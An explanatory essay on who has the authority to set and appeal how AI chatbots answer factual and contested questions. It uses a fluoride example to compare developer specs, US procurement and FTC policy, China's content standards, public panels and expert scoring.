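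The first half of the answer is too confident. In 2024, the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. It found too little evidence to say whether the recommended US level of 0.7 milligrams per litre affects IQ. The second half also depends on how much the town cares about preventing tooth decay, avoiding a possible risk and letting people choose what they drink.

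### When does a fair procedure make the result right?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls distinguishes three kinds of procedure. *Perfect* procedural justice has an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. If a cake should be divided equally, for example, making the person who cuts it take the last piece leads to equal shares. A criminal trial is *imperfect* because it should convict only the guilty, but even a well-run trial can convict an innocent person. A fair bet is *pure*. Nobody can say in advance who ought to win, so any result is fair as long as everyone joined freely and nobody cheated.

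Checking a sum with a calculator is close to a perfect procedure because it almost always gives the right answer. A vote on whether fluoride lowers IQ is an imperfect procedure because the result can be false even if the vote is fair. Choosing a chatbot's name by a fair vote is close to a pure procedure because little besides the vote makes one name the right choice. Whether the vote on keeping fluoride is imperfect or pure depends partly on whether there are moral truths that the result could contradict.

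Rawls adds that a pure procedure makes a result fair only if people actually carry out the procedure. You can't settle a bet by working out who would probably have won. Likewise, a model that predicts how a panel would vote doesn't have the panel's authority.

### What makes the expert the boss?

Estlund, the philosopher behind Coyne's jury example, argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a procedure's authority can rest partly on its tendency to get things right. If only fairness mattered, the town could decide about the fluoride by flipping a coin, which gives both sides the same chance. Voting seems better because voters can respond to reasons. Estlund requires only that a vote be more reliable than chance, in a way that people with any reasonable point of view could accept. People who lose the vote should then accept the decision as binding, but they needn't conclude that they were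 wrong.

Estlund argues that being an expert doesn't by itself give someone the right to decide. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Expertise is a reason to believe someone, but a right to be obeyed needs a justification that the people who have to obey could reasonably accept, and they can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. He makes a similar objection to giving educated people extra votes. They may know more on average, but they may also share biases that outweigh this advantage, even if nobody can say what those biases are.

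Estlund was writing about laws, which people have to obey. If you dislike a chatbot's answer, you can ignore it or try a different chatbot, so a company needs less justification than a legislature does. The company needs stronger justification when users can't easily leave, for example because their school provides only one chatbot, or when every company has to follow the same rule.

### Developers

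A developer decides how its model should treat facts and controversies, and its authority comes mainly from owning the model. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the company the most authority, followed by the businesses that build on its models and then users. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes this order in an earlier version.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Do not lie" as user-level rules, near the bottom of the spec's hierarchy, so users could override them. Somebody practising for a debate, for example, may want the best one-sided case against fluoride. Businesses had less freedom to mislead users. They couldn't present a model as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*.

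*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's model to match its confidence to the evidence, even when that conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. It also asks the model to speak plainly where the evidence is clear and to withhold its opinion where informed people disagree because of their values. By these standards, the fluoride answer is wrong both to overstate the evidence and to tell the town what to do.

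Developers have a good claim to write the first version of such rules. Somebody has to tell the model what to do, and the developer can change its behaviour quickly and is answerable if it causes harm. Publishing the rules lets outsiders notice when the model breaks them. Askell and colleagues promise that Anthropic will be open about how Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended.

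The main danger is self-interest, because a company can write a fair rule about fluoride more easily than one about its own safety record. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* asks how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic will affect its answers to researchers investigating the company, or to customers comparing it with competitors.

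Users can complain, but they have no right to a ruling from anyone outside the company. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* also objects that the constitution doesn't identify who has to approve changes to it. (The listed authors include several Claude models, so the system that the rules govern had some part in writing them.)

### Governments as customers

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, relies on the government's power as a customer. It accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market, but claims a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

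Russell Vought, the White House budget director, turned the order into contract terms. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells federal agencies to require two things when they buy a language model:

- *Truth-seeking* means that the model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
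- *Ideological neutrality* means that developers don't deliberately build in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The fluoride answer would fail the first requirement because it hides a gap in the evidence. A federal employee could report it, and the agency could eventually end the contract if the vendor refused to correct the problem. Vought's memo lists documents that agencies can request, including the results of bias tests, but it names no independent body to decide whether an answer was true, which leaves that judgement to the agency. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

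Agencies have applied the principles differently. Defense Department guidance from October 2026 gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice of a suspected violation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, had already chosen a looser rule. Its new clause replaced the principles with a duty to make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). The government can still assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026).

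A vendor can use the Defense Department's process to defend its model, but members of the public who get a wrong answer from a government chatbot have nothing comparable. Vendors must give users a way to send feedback, though Vought accepts a general inbox.

### Governments as regulators

Rules for the private market reach far more people. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs". The agency responded in July 2026 with a proposed policy statement (FTC, 2026). It argues that users expect objective and accurate answers, so a company that secretly distorts its model's answers for ideological reasons may be deceiving its customers. The FTC gave Colorado's AI law as an example of a state pushing companies to do this, but Moriarty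 (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that Colorado had already replaced that law.

The proposal is narrower than its title, which refers to "the suppression of accuracy". Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* says that it covers deliberate steering, not ordinary mistakes, and that a company can change what users expect by disclosing what it does. Moriarty reads it as allowing the FTC to act on what a company claims about its chatbot, but not on the chatbot's own statements. A company could therefore sell an openly partisan chatbot. The statement was still a proposal in late September 2026, when DiResta discussed it in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*.

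There is a reasonable case for giving a government this role, because a regulator can demand a chatbot's hidden instructions, which users can't see. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, argues that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical guidance. The FTC's statement cites one developer's finding that, more than 90% of the time, people accept a model's output without checking it.

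Groups that often disagree about regulation objected to the proposal. Writing for a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". In *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, warns of a "Federal Truth Commission". Moriarty's narrower reading answers part of this worry. But to prove that a company steered its chatbot away from accurate answers, the FTC would sometimes have to decide what the accurate answer was.

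"Accurate" can also be ambiguous. The FTC treats a state's anti-discrimination requirements as a source of distortion, while the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the idea that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. Suppose a bank trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions, and those officers often rejected reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood. Correcting for this would make the model better at predicting who repays but worse at predicting the officers' decisions. The FTC and the bank could disagree about whether the correction was a distortion, but they could use repayment records to check which version predicts repayment better.

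### China's content rules

China regulates chatbots' answers directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. They also direct providers to make answers more accurate and reliable, give annotators clear rules, and spot-check their labels.

A 2024 technical standard makes these duties measurable. A provider needs a list of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first list and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit prevents a provider from meeting the standard with a model that refuses everything. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

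Some of these rules protect users from fraud or dangerous advice. But a chatbot could also break them by accurately describing the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. Chinese regulators can make that answer a violation, though not a factual mistake. Providers have to respond to users' complaints, but that doesn't help a user who objects that the official rule keeps out a true answer.

Official bodies can be wrong even without censorship. In March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". It later accepted that the virus can spread through the air. A rule that defined correct answers by WHO advice would have penalised models for saying so before the WHO did.

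Governments can also change their position for political reasons. In April 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said he planned to tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to stop recommending fluoride in drinking water. Whatever the merits of that decision, a model trained to repeat official advice would have to change its answer whenever that advice changed. Capture is a particular risk if one party controls the regulator. The FTC voted 2–0 to publish its proposal, although the commission is designed to have five members.

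### Public panels

A panel of ordinary people has a stronger claim to decide how a widely used chatbot should behave, because its members have to live with the results. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, describes a 2023 project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them on Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. The researchers kept statements that did well in every opinion group, a kind of bridging similar to the one in Community Notes.

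The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half and placed more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The researchers trained one model on each set. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias, but it was a research model. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights, to the list it used for Claude 3. It had no obligation to consult the panel before replacing that list in 2026.

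In a 2025 project called collective alignment, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. It then compared the rankings with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted changes, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

In both projects the company chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided what to adopt. Neither company had agreed to be bound by the result, so the panels were advisers, which is a useful role but not the authority role Coyne describes.

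A panel with that power could reasonably decide whether the chatbot should advise towns on fluoride or only set out the arguments, but not whether fluoride lowers IQ. This boundary is easy to cross by accident. One principle from the Anthropic project is to prefer balanced information that reflects "all sides of a situation". Balance suits a town's decision about fluoride, but on a settled fact it could lead a model to present a false claim as a respectable alternative.

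Panels can also be biased without anyone rigging the vote. If the organisers show members a vivid story about a harmed child and leave out the figures on tooth decay, the vote will probably reflect that briefing. A panel of a thousand people can also represent a country fairly well but include very few members of the group a rule affects most.

### Subject experts

Expert scoring is already routine for health answers. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations, most of which apply to only one conversation. An AI judge scores answers against these criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points.

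The physicians' authority comes from their knowledge, which is a good reason to listen to them on factual questions. A physician who knew the fluoride research would have caught the overconfident claim about IQ, but a panel might well have missed it.

But a scoring sheet can mix facts with preferences. Suppose a physician gives 6 points for explaining that the evidence at 0.7 milligrams is insufficient and 4 points for recommending that the town keep its fluoride. An answer that explains the evidence and leaves the decision to the town scores 60%, while one that also makes the recommendation scores 100%. A model trained on this score would learn to make the recommendation. Estlund's objection applies to the 4 points for the recommendation, since knowing how fluoride affects teeth doesn't entitle the physician to decide how the town should weigh dental health against freedom of choice.

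It also matters which experts the developer asks. Dentists know most about tooth decay, while toxicologists and epidemiologists know more about effects on the brain. Each group may give most weight to the harm it sees at work. A profession can have money or reputation at stake. Experts can also agree and still be wrong, as biologists were about the number of human chromosomes.

Outsiders can at least challenge the *HealthBench* criteria in detail, because OpenAI published them. A toxicologist, for example, can cite a study against a single criterion, but OpenAI still decides whether to change the benchmark.

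### What would a fair appeal need?

A fair appeal needs published criteria, so that people can tell what they are contesting. A verdict such as "The answer claims that 0.7 milligrams has no effect on IQ" gives the user something to test, while "The answer was unhelpful" is hard to contest. The criteria should separate facts from policies, because different evidence counts against each.

The decision-maker also has to give reasons. If the company rejects the objection to the fluoride answer, it should name the studies it relied on and explain why the toxicology review didn't change its decision. Otherwise a critic can't tell whether the company considered the review.

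Recording dissent helps whoever appeals the verdict next. Suppose nine reviewers approve the fluoride answer and one objects that the evidence stops at 1.5 milligrams. The nine may win, but if the record includes the objection, a later reviewer will know where to look. Recording dissent also fits Estlund's view that losing a vote doesn't oblige anyone to think they were wrong. Dissenters need protection too, because annotators who lose pay for disagreeing will rarely object.

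The fourth requirement is *a way for new evidence to overturn a consensus*, no matter who reached it or how many agreed. If a good study finds an effect at 0.7 milligrams, the company should have to change the factual label without waiting for most reviewers to change their minds. Epoch AI did something close to this when it corrected 135 mathematics problems that experts had approved. Since almost anyone can claim to have new evidence, the rule could require material that the earlier reviewers hadn't considered, and have it judged by people who didn't make the first decision and haven't seen the vote count.

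Evidence affects the policy half of the answer differently. A new study can't show that the town's priorities are mistaken, but if it finds a risk that the panel believed didn't exist, the panel has a good reason to vote again. The decision goes back to the people with the right to make it, not to the scientists who found the effect.

None of the four claimants offers all of this to ordinary users. Part of the difficulty is scale, since a company can't hold a hearing on each of millions of answers. It could group complaints by the claim they dispute, so that a single ruling on a claim about fluoride covers every conversation that repeats the claim. After correcting a label, the company also has to find the other labels that rest on the same mistake, and users will keep getting the old answer until it retrains the model or changes its instructions.
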